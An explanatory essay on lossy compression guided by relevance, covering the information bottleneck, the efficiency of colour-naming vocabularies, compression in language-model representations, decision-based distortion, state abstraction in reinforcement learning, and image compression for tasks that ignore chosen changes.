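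It also lets them calculate an ideal curve by keeping the shortest assertions first. Suppose a hospital's discharge letter contains three five-word remarks, about the patient's job, her home and the day of her operation, and one 25-word instruction for taking her medicine. With a limit of 15 words, the ideal summary keeps the three remarks, answering three questions out of four, and omits the instruction because it is long.

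Gong and colleagues reduce this problem by arranging the questions in levels, from the main points of a document down to its details, and scoring each level separately. Within a level, every question still counts equally. Each level's weight depends on the task. The language model derives the levels from the document's structure, which reflects what its author chose to emphasise. Gong and colleagues note that a user who wants something else from the document could supply the questions instead.

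## Colour words and language models: relevance defined by a second variable

A designer who cannot say how bad each error is may still know what the compressed data should help to predict. Stored speech must preserve the words if it will be transcribed, or the voice if it will be used to identify the speaker. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) built a general method on this observation in *The information bottleneck method*. They define the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second signal, called the relevance variable. Once the designer chooses that variable, the penalties for errors follow from the data.

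Rate-distortion theory requires the penalties for distortion to be set in advance. Tishby and colleagues objected that in many problems nobody knows beforehand which features of the data to preserve. A transcript contains far fewer bits than the sound of the same speech, so a compressor could discard most of the sound without losing a word. But it would be very hard to write a function that compares two sound waves and measures how many words were lost.

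### The bottleneck objective

Call the original X, the shorter record T and the relevance variable Y. An encoder assigns a record to each original, if necessary at random, and the best encoder minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits the record keeps about the original, and the second contains the bits it provides about Y. The designer chooses β, which sets how many bits of storage one bit about Y is worth. A blank record is best at least until β exceeds 1, because the encoder works from X alone and the record therefore cannot provide more bits about Y than it keeps about X. With a large enough β, the record keeps what helps to predict Y, and it keeps more as β grows. The designer must also know the joint probabilities of X and Y.

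Suppose four bus routes, numbered 1 to 4, run equally often, and Y is whether a bus arrives late. Buses on routes 1 and 2 are late 90% of the time, and those on routes 3 and 4 are late 10% of the time. Recording the route takes 2 bits. Half of all buses are late, so lateness has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.47 bits for someone who knows the route. The route therefore provides 0.53 bits about lateness. Recording only the pair, 1–2 or 3–4, takes 1 bit and keeps all 0.53 bits about lateness. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 also takes 1 bit, but buses in each pair are late half the time, so the record provides no information about lateness.

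As with the house numbers, what to record depends on the question. If odd-numbered buses go to the station and a passenger wants to know whether the bus was one of them, recording only whether it was in the pair 1–2 or 3–4 provides no information, because each pair contains one odd number. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives the exact answer.

### How the penalties follow from the data

Someone who knows the original x would forecast Y with the probabilities p(y|x). Someone who has only the record t would use p(y|t). On average, the second forecaster's extra logarithmic loss is

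D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y|t)]

This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which is zero when they agree. Route 1 has no penalty when grouped with route 2. Its penalty is 0.53 bits in a group that is late half the time, and 2.54 bits if the record leads a reader to expect a delay only 10% of the time.

The average divergence over all originals and records equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about Y that the record has lost. The encoder cannot change I(X;Y), so maximizing the information kept about Y minimizes the average divergence. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure rather than assuming it. When they solved for the best encoder, the divergence appeared where the distortion measure appears in the solution to Shannon's problem.

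In Shannon's problem, however, the designer fixes the penalties beforehand. Here the penalty depends on p(y|t), which depends on which originals share the record. The solution therefore has to satisfy three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), summed over x

The first equation makes an original most likely to receive a record whose forecast is close to its own, and a larger β strengthens this tendency. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second equation gives the frequency of each record, and the third gives the forecast a reader should draw from that record. A program can start from a guess and apply the equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. This procedure always converges, but not necessarily to the best solution.

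For the buses, a blank record is best until β reaches about 1.6. At β = 2, the best encoder puts each bus in the right group about 95% of the time. Over long blocks, this encoding takes 0.70 bits per bus instead of 1 and keeps 0.41 of the 0.53 bits of information about lateness. At β = 5, the best encoder puts fewer than one bus in 6,000 in the wrong group.

### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic for Y if p(y|t) = p(y|x) for every original x and its summary t, so the original is no longer needed to predict Y. In bottleneck terms, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The pair of routes is a sufficient statistic for lateness. For someone estimating the bias of a coin from ten flips, the number of heads is sufficient, which reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 counts. The count is sufficient only if the thrower used the same coin throughout. Someone who suspects that the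 thrower swapped coins halfway also needs the order of the flips.

Real data seldom have a short summary that is exactly sufficient. Suppose the four routes are late 90%, 85%, 15% and 10% of the time. The pairs are no longer sufficient, because routes 1 and 2 now give different forecasts. But they lose only 0.004 of the 0.46 bits that the route provides about lateness, and they still save a whole bit. Keeping all four routes separate is better only if β is above about 240.

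### Colour names as a compressed code

People can distinguish far more colours than they have common words for, so a colour vocabulary is a lossy code. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether the world's languages compress colour efficiently. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added similar data for English and excluded 15 languages with too few responses from the numerical tests.

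In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, but not precisely. A bell-shaped distribution over neighbouring colours in CIELAB represents the speaker's belief. CIELAB is a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours corresponds to how different they look. The distribution's standard deviation is 8 units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The speaker chooses words with the frequencies found in the survey, so if 70% of a language's speakers gave a chip a certain name, the model speaker uses that name for it 70% of the time.

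The listener is an ideal reasoner who knows how speakers use each word and how often each colour comes up. When the listener hears "blue", they average the beliefs that might have led the speaker to choose the word, weighting each by its probability. The penalty is the divergence between the speaker's belief and the listener's. In the terms used above, X is the speaker's belief, T is the word and Y is the colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues call I(X;T) the complexity of a vocabulary and I(T;Y) its accuracy. A language with one colour word has zero complexity and zero accuracy, because listeners learn nothing about the colour from hearing the word.

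Without the blur in the speaker's belief, Y would be the original itself, and every vocabulary would gain one bit of accuracy for each bit of complexity. A word covering a random half of the chips would be as efficient as one covering all the dark ones, just as the bits of a house number all counted equally under logarithmic loss. The blur makes a word for neighbouring colours lose less accuracy than a word for scattered ones. For two bell-shaped beliefs of equal width in a continuous space, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The criterion is therefore closely related to squared error, but in a space that researchers fitted to human colour vision.

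### How close vocabularies come to the limit

Each value of β has a best possible vocabulary, and together these vocabularies form a curve of the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues matched each language with the β at which it fell least short of the optimum. The shortfall averaged 0.18, versus 0.70 under an earlier theory, adapted for comparison, which measures complexity by the number of common colour words.

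The fitted values of β averaged 1.03. In a workshop paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), the same researchers note that a language needs only one colour word when β is 1 or less. Real vocabularies are therefore in the range where accuracy counts for only slightly more than simplicity, and where each additional bit of complexity brings the largest gain in accuracy.

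The best artificial vocabularies also look like the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. The bottleneck does better because of how it treats the boundaries between words. Speakers of one language often disagree about the same chip. The bottleneck predicts such disagreement, as it did for the buses at β = 2, while the earlier theory assigns exactly one word to each chip. When Zaslavsky and colleagues reduced each language to its most common word for each chip, the two theories did about equally well.

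To check whether any sensible vocabulary would easily come close to the limit, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's colour vocabulary by shifting all its categories around the circle of hues. This keeps the categories' relative positions but moves their boundaries, such as the one between green and blue. The real vocabulary did better than all its variants in 93% of languages, and better than most of them in the rest. This is good evidence that the position of the boundaries matters, although shifted copies of human vocabularies are only a small sample of the alternatives.

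As β rises, the best vocabulary gains words one at a time, each at a critical value of β. The order roughly matches the historical order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed for colour terms in 1969: dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. A new category starts out weak, with little agreement about its name. For example, Agarabi and Dyimini both have six main colour categories, but blue is well established in Dyimini, while there is still little agreement on its name in Agarabi.

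### Objections to the colour study

The model makes one clear mistake in the predicted order by introducing yellow first. Languages with few colour words have terms for black, white and red, but no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute this mistake to the uneven distribution of the test chips in CIELAB, where yellow stands out. They suggest that the simplest vocabularies may be reasonably efficient without being optimal. This is possible, but if so, a theory of optimal vocabularies cannot explain why those languages have the words they do.

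The results also depend on how often people need to talk about each colour, which nobody has measured for these languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data, partly by looking for frequencies at which words identify colours well, which somewhat favours their hypothesis. To guard against overfitting, they tested each language with frequencies estimated from others. If all colours are equally common instead, the languages remain fairly close to the limit, with an average shortfall of 0.24, but the difference between real and artificial vocabularies more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.39. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the theory predicts their categories.

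*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) raises the related objection that many possible vocabularies are highly efficient in the bottleneck sense but do not resemble human ones. Something else must narrow the choice, and the paper argues that it is the way languages change as people learn them from one another and use them to communicate.

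We may also learn little about people in particular from the efficiency of their colour words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required them to tell colours apart by exchanging signals. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks using discrete signals, like words. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour categories are a general property of discrete communication and do not require human biology.

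*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* uses a different Y, based on the idea that colour words might help people identify objects. X is an object's average colour in a photograph, and Y is its type, one of 91 that include apple and banana. The best boundaries then separate common kinds of object, rather than the colours that look most different. The method had some success in finding recognisable colour classes. People use colour words both to identify objects and to distinguish colours by appearance, and the mathematics cannot determine which use shaped the vocabulary.

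The bottleneck account extends beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same speaker-listener model to names for containers and animals and again found vocabularies close to the limit.

### Do neural networks compress what they learn?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to produce an answer. If X is the input, T the representation and Y the correct answer, the bottleneck can describe what the network keeps. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large language models and recounts the dispute that preceded the work.

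In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that networks learn in two phases. Their representations first gain information about the answer (fitting), then lose information about the input that the answer does not require (compression). Compression was supposed to help the network handle new examples. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2019 that the compression could come from the type of function each unit applies to its inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues found that same year that networks do not always need compression to handle new examples.

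Part of the difficulty is measuring how much information a network discards. In a network with no added noise, two different inputs almost always have different representations, so strictly speaking very little is lost. To get a useful figure, researchers group similar representations and count the groups. If a unit's output levels off at 1 for large inputs, many different inputs produce values such as 0.998 and 0.999, which fall into the same group. The measured information then drops, even though a finer measurement might still distinguish those inputs. A compression phase may therefore reflect the shape of the unit's function as much as a change in what the network has learned.

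### Measuring compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues needed a method that worked for far larger networks. They scale every representation to the same length and compare its direction with 100 randomly chosen directions. They then divide each representation among the 100 directions in proportion to a closeness score. Averaging these divisions over many texts gives a probability distribution, whose entropy measures how widely the representations are spread. If the representations of one token, such as "bank", are concentrated in a few directions, their entropy is low. The estimate of I(X;T) is the average drop in entropy when the token is known. Grouping the same representations by the token that follows gives the estimate of I(T;Y).

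In principle, X is all the preceding text and Y is all the following text, because training adjusts each representation to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. But most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore considered at most four tokens in each direction, and their estimates for four tokens were noisy. They used 10,000 samples from C4, a broad collection of web pages.

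The researchers followed three sizes of OLMo2, a model family whose developers publish versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the current and the following token rose at first. Later, as the model's prediction errors levelled off, information about the current token fell while information about the following token held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then wavered and drifted slowly away from the limit, perhaps because it was too small for the amount of training text.

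These patterns persisted when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions instead of 100, or used other collections of text, so they probably do not depend on one arbitrary setting. The measure is still coarse. In the largest OLMo2 model, which has 64 layers, it reduces the 5,120 numbers in each representation to 100 shares per layer and ignores their overall size. Conklin and colleagues say that their figures are useful for comparing models on the same data but do not estimate the true entropy. A fall in I(X;T) therefore shows that representations of different tokens have become more similar in direction, but not that the model has forgotten something.

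### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared compression with benchmark performance across 47 publicly available models from six families. They summarised each model's compression by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality, and its performance by its average score on six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, scientific knowledge and following instructions. Models with higher ratios tended to score better (rank correlation 0.52). Lower I(X;T) alone was also associated with better scores (−0.38), but I(T;Y) alone had almost no correlation with them (0.08).

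A correlation of 0.52 leaves much of the ranking unexplained. It also does not establish a cause, and neither did the earlier correlation between text compression and ability. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved version to keep, but they have not tested either use.

The ratio predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with following exact instructions, such as a required word count, was only 0.07. Conklin and colleagues then took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and measured how much information the representations contained about which answer was preferred. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the average score and 0.39 with instruction following. Some of the advantage may come from the data, since raters often preferred the more accurate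 answer. Even so, information about this second variable, which the researchers had chosen, predicted performance better than the general efficiency of the compression did.

### What "optimal" means for the next token

A ratio of 1 means that everything the representation keeps about its input helps to predict what follows, but the representation may keep very little. For example, one that distinguished only capital letters from small ones could have a ratio near 1 if capitals were a good guide to the next token, yet it would be useless for almost anything else. Every point on the bottleneck curve is optimal for some β, including the point at one end where the representation keeps nothing.

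Conklin and colleagues could not calculate the true curve, because that would require finding the best possible encoder for all of natural language. They used the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead. No encoder that works only from X can exceed this line, but the true limit may be lower, so a model some way below the line might already be as efficient as the data allow. Their estimates could also exceed the line, because a representation depends on the whole preceding text, while their X covers at most four tokens. The representation could therefore provide more information about the next token than about those four.

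The choice of Y matters more. If Y is the text that follows, a detail is relevant to the extent that it changes the probabilities of later words on web pages. The Hutter Prize also scores entries by total bits, regardless of what depends on those bits, but an entrant must still preserve every dose of medicine in the text, whereas a language model with limited capacity can lose some of them.

### The blurry JPEG

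In his 2023 essay, which opens with the Xerox copiers, Chiang describes ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the Web. He imagines someone who is about to lose internet access and has a server with only 1% of the space needed to store all the Web's text. A program could store statistical patterns instead of the words and use them to answer questions in fluent prose. It could not give exact quotations, and it would fill gaps by inventing some answers. Chiang regards chatbots' false statements as compression artefacts of this kind, which, like the copiers' wrong digits, do not look like errors.

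If anything, this picture overstates how much of its training text a model can keep. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or 4,000 per parameter, so it cannot have stored more than a small part of the text word for word.

Chiang thinks the loss also makes language models look more intelligent than they are. If ChatGPT answered every question with an exact quotation, people would treat it as a slightly better search engine, but because it rephrases, it resembles a student who has understood the lesson. He cited poor arithmetic as evidence against such understanding. The shortest way to store a million worked sums is a calculator program, yet GPT-3 got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models are much better at arithmetic, so the example no longer supports a general claim about language models.

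In the blog post *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Cho accepts the essay's comparison but draws a different conclusion. He treats compression as replacing one probability distribution with a simpler one. JPEG turns many slightly different photographs into the same copy, so there are fewer possible copies than originals. Training a language model likewise replaces the distribution of its training text with an approximation, which can lose something that was common in the original or give a high probability to something that never occurred there. The second kind of error is unwanted in JPEG, but a language model that gave no probability to new sentences could only repeat old ones. Cho identifies this kind of error with generalisation, the ability to deal with cases outside the training data.

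Cho is right that novelty alone is not a fault, but his account does not distinguish a correct explanation in new words from a made-up birthplace, both of which are absent from the training data. Chiang does distinguish them, accepting rewording and rejecting fabrication when someone wants facts, though he was unsure whether a model could have one without the other. Telling them apart requires a criterion based on truth. Next-token training supplies such a criterion only indirectly, by rewarding a model for predicting true statements that people wrote down. If a person's birthplace appears once in trillions of tokens, getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the average loss.

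Chiang also said he would drop the comparison with lossy compression if models began to produce text good enough to train new models, since repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse. This test is less clear for a language model than for a photocopier, because people or programs can check the generated text and keep only the good part. This selection adds information that the first model did not have.

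### What the designer still has to choose

The information bottleneck replaces the choice of a distortion measure with the choice of Y and β, which is often an improvement. A table of penalties for 1,000 originals and 100 possible records has 100,000 entries, and few people could fill it in sensibly. Choosing Y is one decision, and the entries then follow from examples in which X and Y occur together. For speech recognition, a collection of recordings with transcripts is much easier to obtain than a formula for how much each change in the sound damages the words.

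However, the examples have to exist, and Tishby and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the joint probabilities. With few examples, chance patterns look like relevant information. In the colour study, Zaslavsky and colleagues built Y from a theory of vision and a chosen amount of blur, not from examples. They therefore supplied knowledge about people through p(y|x) rather than through a table of penalties.

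The method also gives every bit of information about Y equal weight. Suppose a nurse's notes should help predict which of two equally popular meals each patient will order and whether a drug will cause an allergic reaction, which happens to one patient in a hundred. The meal has an entropy of 1 bit and the reaction only 0.08 bits. If the notes must lose 0.08 bits per patient, the bottleneck scores losing all the information about reactions the same as losing 8% of the information about meals. To protect the information about reactions, a designer can make the reaction the only relevance variable, or return to a table of penalties and set a large penalty for missing a reaction.

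The theory does not supply β either. In the colour study, researchers fitted it to existing languages. An engineer building something new has to decide how much storage a bit about Y is worth, or set a limit on one of the two quantities and let that determine β. Choosing β is usually easier than choosing Y, because storage has a price and the engineer can try several values. An unsuitable Y is harder to correct, because a record made to predict delays no longer contains the bus's destination when someone asks for it.

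## Compressing for use: one known decision, then tasks not yet known

In the example of the nurse's notes, the bottleneck treated a lost bit about an allergy like a lost bit about a meal. A designer who knows which decision the notes will serve can use the consequences instead. Distortion is then the payoff that a person loses by acting on the summary instead of on the full facts:

d(x, a) = max u(x, a′) − u(x, a), where the maximum is over all available actions a′

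Here u(x, a) is the payoff of taking action a when the facts are x. The best available action has zero distortion, even if all the options are bad. The table of penalties now pairs facts with actions, so the copy no longer has to resemble the original.

### One decision at a time

Suppose the weather is either dry or wet and either calm or windy, and the four combinations are equally likely. A full record takes two bits. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella loses 1 point by carrying it on a dry day and 4 points by getting caught in the rain without it. With no information, the best choice is to carry the umbrella every day, which loses half a point on average. One bit for wet or dry reduces the loss to zero, while one bit for calm or windy leaves it at half a point. For someone who cycles to work unless it is windy, only the wind bit is useful. A person who has to make both decisions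 needs both bits, which is the full record.

A summary for a single known decision never has to be longer than the name of the chosen action. Suppose that wind makes the umbrella useless, so it is worth taking only when the weather is wet and calm. The choice now depends on both rain and wind, but one bit is still enough to record "take it" or "leave it". The cyclist can't always tell from this bit whether it is windy, because "leave it" covers dry and calm, dry and windy, and wet and windy weather.

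### Organisms that notice only what matters

An animal makes many kinds of decision, but their effects can all be measured on one scale, its fitness. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, used this idea to estimate how much an organism needs to know about its surroundings. Their model environment has N equally likely states. The organism turns each state into a percept, and a table gives the penalty for mistaking any state for any other. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is dangerous, but mistaking it for a lion does little harm. Perception also uses energy in proportion to the number of bits, so the fittest organism has the lowest combined penalty from mistakes and energy use.

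Marzen and DeDeo filled the table with random penalties and calculated the rate-distortion function for larger and larger environments. The result depends on whether the organism tolerates an average penalty above the smallest that any confusion can have. If it does, the number of bits it needs levels off as N grows, because harmless confusions increase as fast as the number of states. Suppose it tolerates 1% of the average penalty for guessing at random, and the penalties follow an exponential distribution that starts at zero. About one pair of states in 100 then has a penalty within the tolerance. The organism only has to narrow the possibilities to about a hundredth of the total, which takes at most 6.6 bits however many states there are. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the bound is 10 bits, whereas identifying one of a billion states exactly would take 30.

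An organism that tolerates less than the smallest penalty has no harmless confusions to exploit, so the number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of N. Marzen and DeDeo expect evolution to leave organisms near this boundary when the environment becomes more complex faster than the resources needed for perception fall. These organisms would barely be able to tell apart the things whose confusion matters least.

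Marzen and DeDeo did not test this mathematical model on animals. Its constant bound requires the number of harmless confusions to grow in proportion to the number of states. The bound still held when they gave the penalties some simple correlations, but it fails for a quantity such as temperature under squared error, where a wider range always takes more bits. The model also assumes that the organism's perception suits the current penalties. For example, a forager can safely treat two mushrooms as the same until it moves to a forest where one is poisonous.

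### Programs that keep only what affects reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns to collect more numerical rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent can learn faster by treating several states as one, which researchers call state abstraction. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a strict rule that lets an agent merge two states if every action brings the same reward in both and gives the same chance of moving to each merged group. Looser rules merge any states that have the same best action, just as the umbrella record keeps only "leave it".

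DeepMind's MuZero learns which details of a game it can ignore. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it turns a game position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each possible move. Training scores only its predictions of reward, value and choice of move. The numbers need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, so MuZero can ignore a cloud drifting across the background of a video game. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari games.

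Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. To find the value of a state, a planner repeatedly computes

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, v is the current estimate of each state's value, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The action A comes from a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Two models of an environment are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same results for all of them. A model can therefore be wrong about anything that does not change these sums.

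A new reward can depend on something the agent has learned to ignore. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) demonstrates this with a simulated lock that has three dials with five positions each, giving 125 states. In the training lock, the right-hand dial didn't affect the reward, so an abstraction could ignore it and keep only 25 states. Reusing this abstraction made learning significantly faster on a new lock where the dial was still irrelevant. On another lock, where the dial did matter, the agent could not reuse the abstraction without changing it. Abstractions fitted to the values in the training task could prevent an agent from finding the best policy for a new task.

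In *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021), agents planned in simulated rooms containing objects such as keys. Abstractions based on one reward led to worse plans when the goal changed, but an abstraction that did not depend on rewards could be reused. Such an abstraction has to keep distinctions that no current goal requires.

MuZero's model can also fail when the reward stays the same. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards their models predicted with the real ones. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from those that had produced the training data. This matters less in play because MuZero's search favours moves to which its learned policy already gives high probability, and the model is more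 accurate for those moves. The information MuZero keeps therefore depends on its past behaviour as well as its goal.

### Why arbitrary questions rule out loss

Now suppose that anyone may later ask any yes-or-no question about the data. If two different originals, x and x′, have the same record, someone who has only the record must answer "Was the original x?" the same way for both, and will be wrong for one of them. Therefore, only lossless storage guarantees that every question can be answered correctly.

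Having to answer even a few questions can rule out lossy compression. The answers to "Is it wet?" and "Is it windy?" together distinguish all four kinds of weather. Grimm and colleagues proved a similar result for value equivalence. As a designer adds policies and functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model is left. If the rewards are known and the environment has a finite number of states and actions, this takes only as many suitable policies as there are actions and as many suitable functions as there are states.

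According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that performs well enough on a diverse enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An algorithm can extract this model from the agent's choices, and the model is more accurate if the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, although randomness makes the extracted model less accurate.

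These theorems concern how the environment responds to actions, and they apply to states as the researcher has described them, so they do not require an agent to remember everything. If the description omits the colour of the walls, no goal in the set can depend on that colour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a useful world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

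*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* considers a controller that must summarise its data before it learns which game it is playing. If any difference in what the data imply about some system would change the best strategy in at least one possible game, the smallest summary that allows optimal play must keep everything the data imply about that system. It can drop the rest, such as random sensor noise, but only because someone has specified which system the games will be about.

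### Twelve facts and one question

Suppose a file holds twelve independent 10-bit facts, such as numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a user will ask for exactly one of them. If the person writing a summary knows which one, the summary needs only 10 bits. Otherwise it needs all 120, even though the user will need only 10 of them, because a reader who can recover any fact from the summary can recover all twelve by going through them in turn.

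The summary needs 120 bits if every question must have an exact answer. It can be shorter if some questions are unlikely and can go without one. Suppose that half of users ask for the first fact, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third, while the other nine facts share the remaining eighth. A 30-bit summary of the first three facts then gives 87.5% of users an exact answer. The summary could still be bad if one of the other nine facts is an allergy. To account for this, the designer can multiply the payoff lost on each question by the question's probability and add up the results. The sum is an ordinary distortion criterion, so Shannon's theory applies again. But the designer needs to know the possible questions, how likely each one is, and how much depends on the answer.

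Tolerating small errors also saves space. With 5 bits per fact, or 60 in total, a reader can give any of the numbers to within 16 but, as with the house numbers, cannot tell whether it is odd or even.

Knowing what kind of question users will ask can save space, even without probabilities for the individual questions. Suppose users will ask only which of two numbers is larger. There are 66 such questions, and the writer doesn't know which will come up. The rank order of the twelve numbers is enough to answer them all, and storing it takes log₂(12!), or about 29 bits, if no two numbers are equal. The writer can discard the other 91 bits without changing any answer.

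### Tasks that ignore certain changes

The rank order is enough because the answers stay the same when the numbers change but keep their order. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to compress images for tasks that are not known in advance. The designer chooses changes that should not affect any task of interest, such as rotating, cropping or brightening a picture. Two images are equivalent if these changes can turn one into the other. A task is permitted if equivalent images always give the same probabilities for its answer.

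Let R[Y|X] be the lowest average logarithmic loss that anyone can achieve when predicting the answer Y from the image X. The distortion of a record Z is the largest increase in this loss on any permitted task:

D = max (R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X]), over all permitted tasks Y

Nobody could check every permitted task, but it is enough to check the hardest, which is to identify the group of equivalent images that contains the original. Call this group M(X). The answer to any permitted task depends on the image only through its group, so a record that identifies the group supports them all. Dubois and colleagues prove that the lowest rate at which no permitted task loses more than δ bits is

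Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ = H[X] − H[X|M(X)] − δ

for δ up to H[M(X)], after which the rate is zero. H[X] is the cost of storing the image exactly. H[X|M(X)] is the number of bits needed to pick out the original within its group, which the designer can save at no cost to the permitted tasks. For example, if the source is 1,000 fair coin flips and no task depends on their order, M(X) is the number of heads. Recording it takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. If the designer permits no changes at all, every image is in a group of its own, and with δ = 0 the formula gives the rate for lossless storage.

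### From the theorem to a compressor

To apply this to real images, Dubois and colleagues train networks on randomly altered copies. In one method, the encoder receives an altered image and the decoder must produce the original. Training penalises both errors and long files, so the encoder saves bits by leaving out the alteration. On handwritten digits that had been rotated, shifted and stretched, this method used 48 bits per image, compared with 130 for a network trained to reproduce the altered image.

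Their other method does not reconstruct the image. The network compresses two altered copies of the same picture and must match them among compressed copies of many other pictures. It therefore needs to keep only enough information to recognise a picture despite the alterations. On one collection of small photographs, this produced files 121 times smaller than lossless PNG with no loss of classification accuracy. WebP, a standard lossy format, produced files 13 times smaller than PNG and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

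For their largest test, Dubois and colleagues used CLIP, a network already trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. In the theory's terms, a caption is an altered version of its picture. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a small coder to compress its output. They tested this compressor on eight collections not used to train it, with a separate small classifier for each.

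| Images | Saving compared with JPEG | Accuracy from compressed files | Accuracy from uncompressed CLIP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 1,104 times | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| STL (small photographs) | 35 times | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| PCam (biological tissue) | 64 times | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| Cars | 131 times | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR10 (very small photographs) | 7 times | 95.2% | 95.3% |
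| Food | 109 times | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| Pets | 150 times | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 126 times | 93.4% | 93.2% |

An average ImageNet photograph shrank from about 1.5 million bits to 1,350, or about 170 bytes. A strong classifier scored 76.1% on the original photographs, so compression lost essentially no accuracy on this task. The reduction was a thousandfold because ImageNet's JPEG files are large. Compressed files were between 1,200 and 1,500 bits in every collection, so the reduction varied mainly with the size of the JPEGs, and around a hundredfold is more typical. Accuracy fell most on the tissue images, perhaps because the small coder was trained on everyday photographs.

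Dubois and colleagues also argue that the compressed files keep all the information needed for perfect classification, since they found no images with different labels that had the same compressed file. This is much weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because a random serial number for each image would pass the same test, but nobody could use it to tell whether a new image showed a cat.

### Who decides which changes do not matter

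The size of the saving depends heavily on the permitted changes. On handwritten digits, Dubois and colleagues tried three sets of changes, none of which altered which digit the image showed. The rate fell from 185 bits to 79 and then to 5.7 as the changes removed more information. The last set allowed any image to be replaced with another image of the same digit. This requires someone to have labelled the digits already, so choosing the changes amounted to choosing the task.

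The researchers chose the rotations and crops themselves. With CLIP, the people who wrote the images' captions made much of that choice, because differences they seldom mentioned had little effect on the training. To compare the two kinds of change, Dubois and colleagues used two networks of the same design, one trained with captions and the other with standard alterations such as cropping and flipping. After compression, the caption network identified 68% of cars correctly and the other 30%. But the caption network did worse on tissue (79% against 81%) and on the very small photographs (66% against 79%). CLIP had also learned from an unusually large collection of images, which may explain part of its advantage on cars.

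A change that is harmless for one task can ruin another. Mirroring a photograph does not stop anyone from recognising a cat, but it reverses left and right in an X-ray. Small changes also add up. If every image is equivalent to a slightly rotated copy, repeated small rotations make it equivalent to an upside-down one, so the theory groups 6 with 9. A network trained only on small rotations may still distinguish them by keeping information that the theory would discard.

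Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that discarded information cannot be recovered if the tasks change. Their example is segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each object. The caption "A dog on a beach" may be accurate, but it does not show the dog's outline. They suggest keeping one original and compressing only the duplicates, such as the thousands of copies of ImageNet. This would save a great deal of space overall, but someone would still have to store the original in full.

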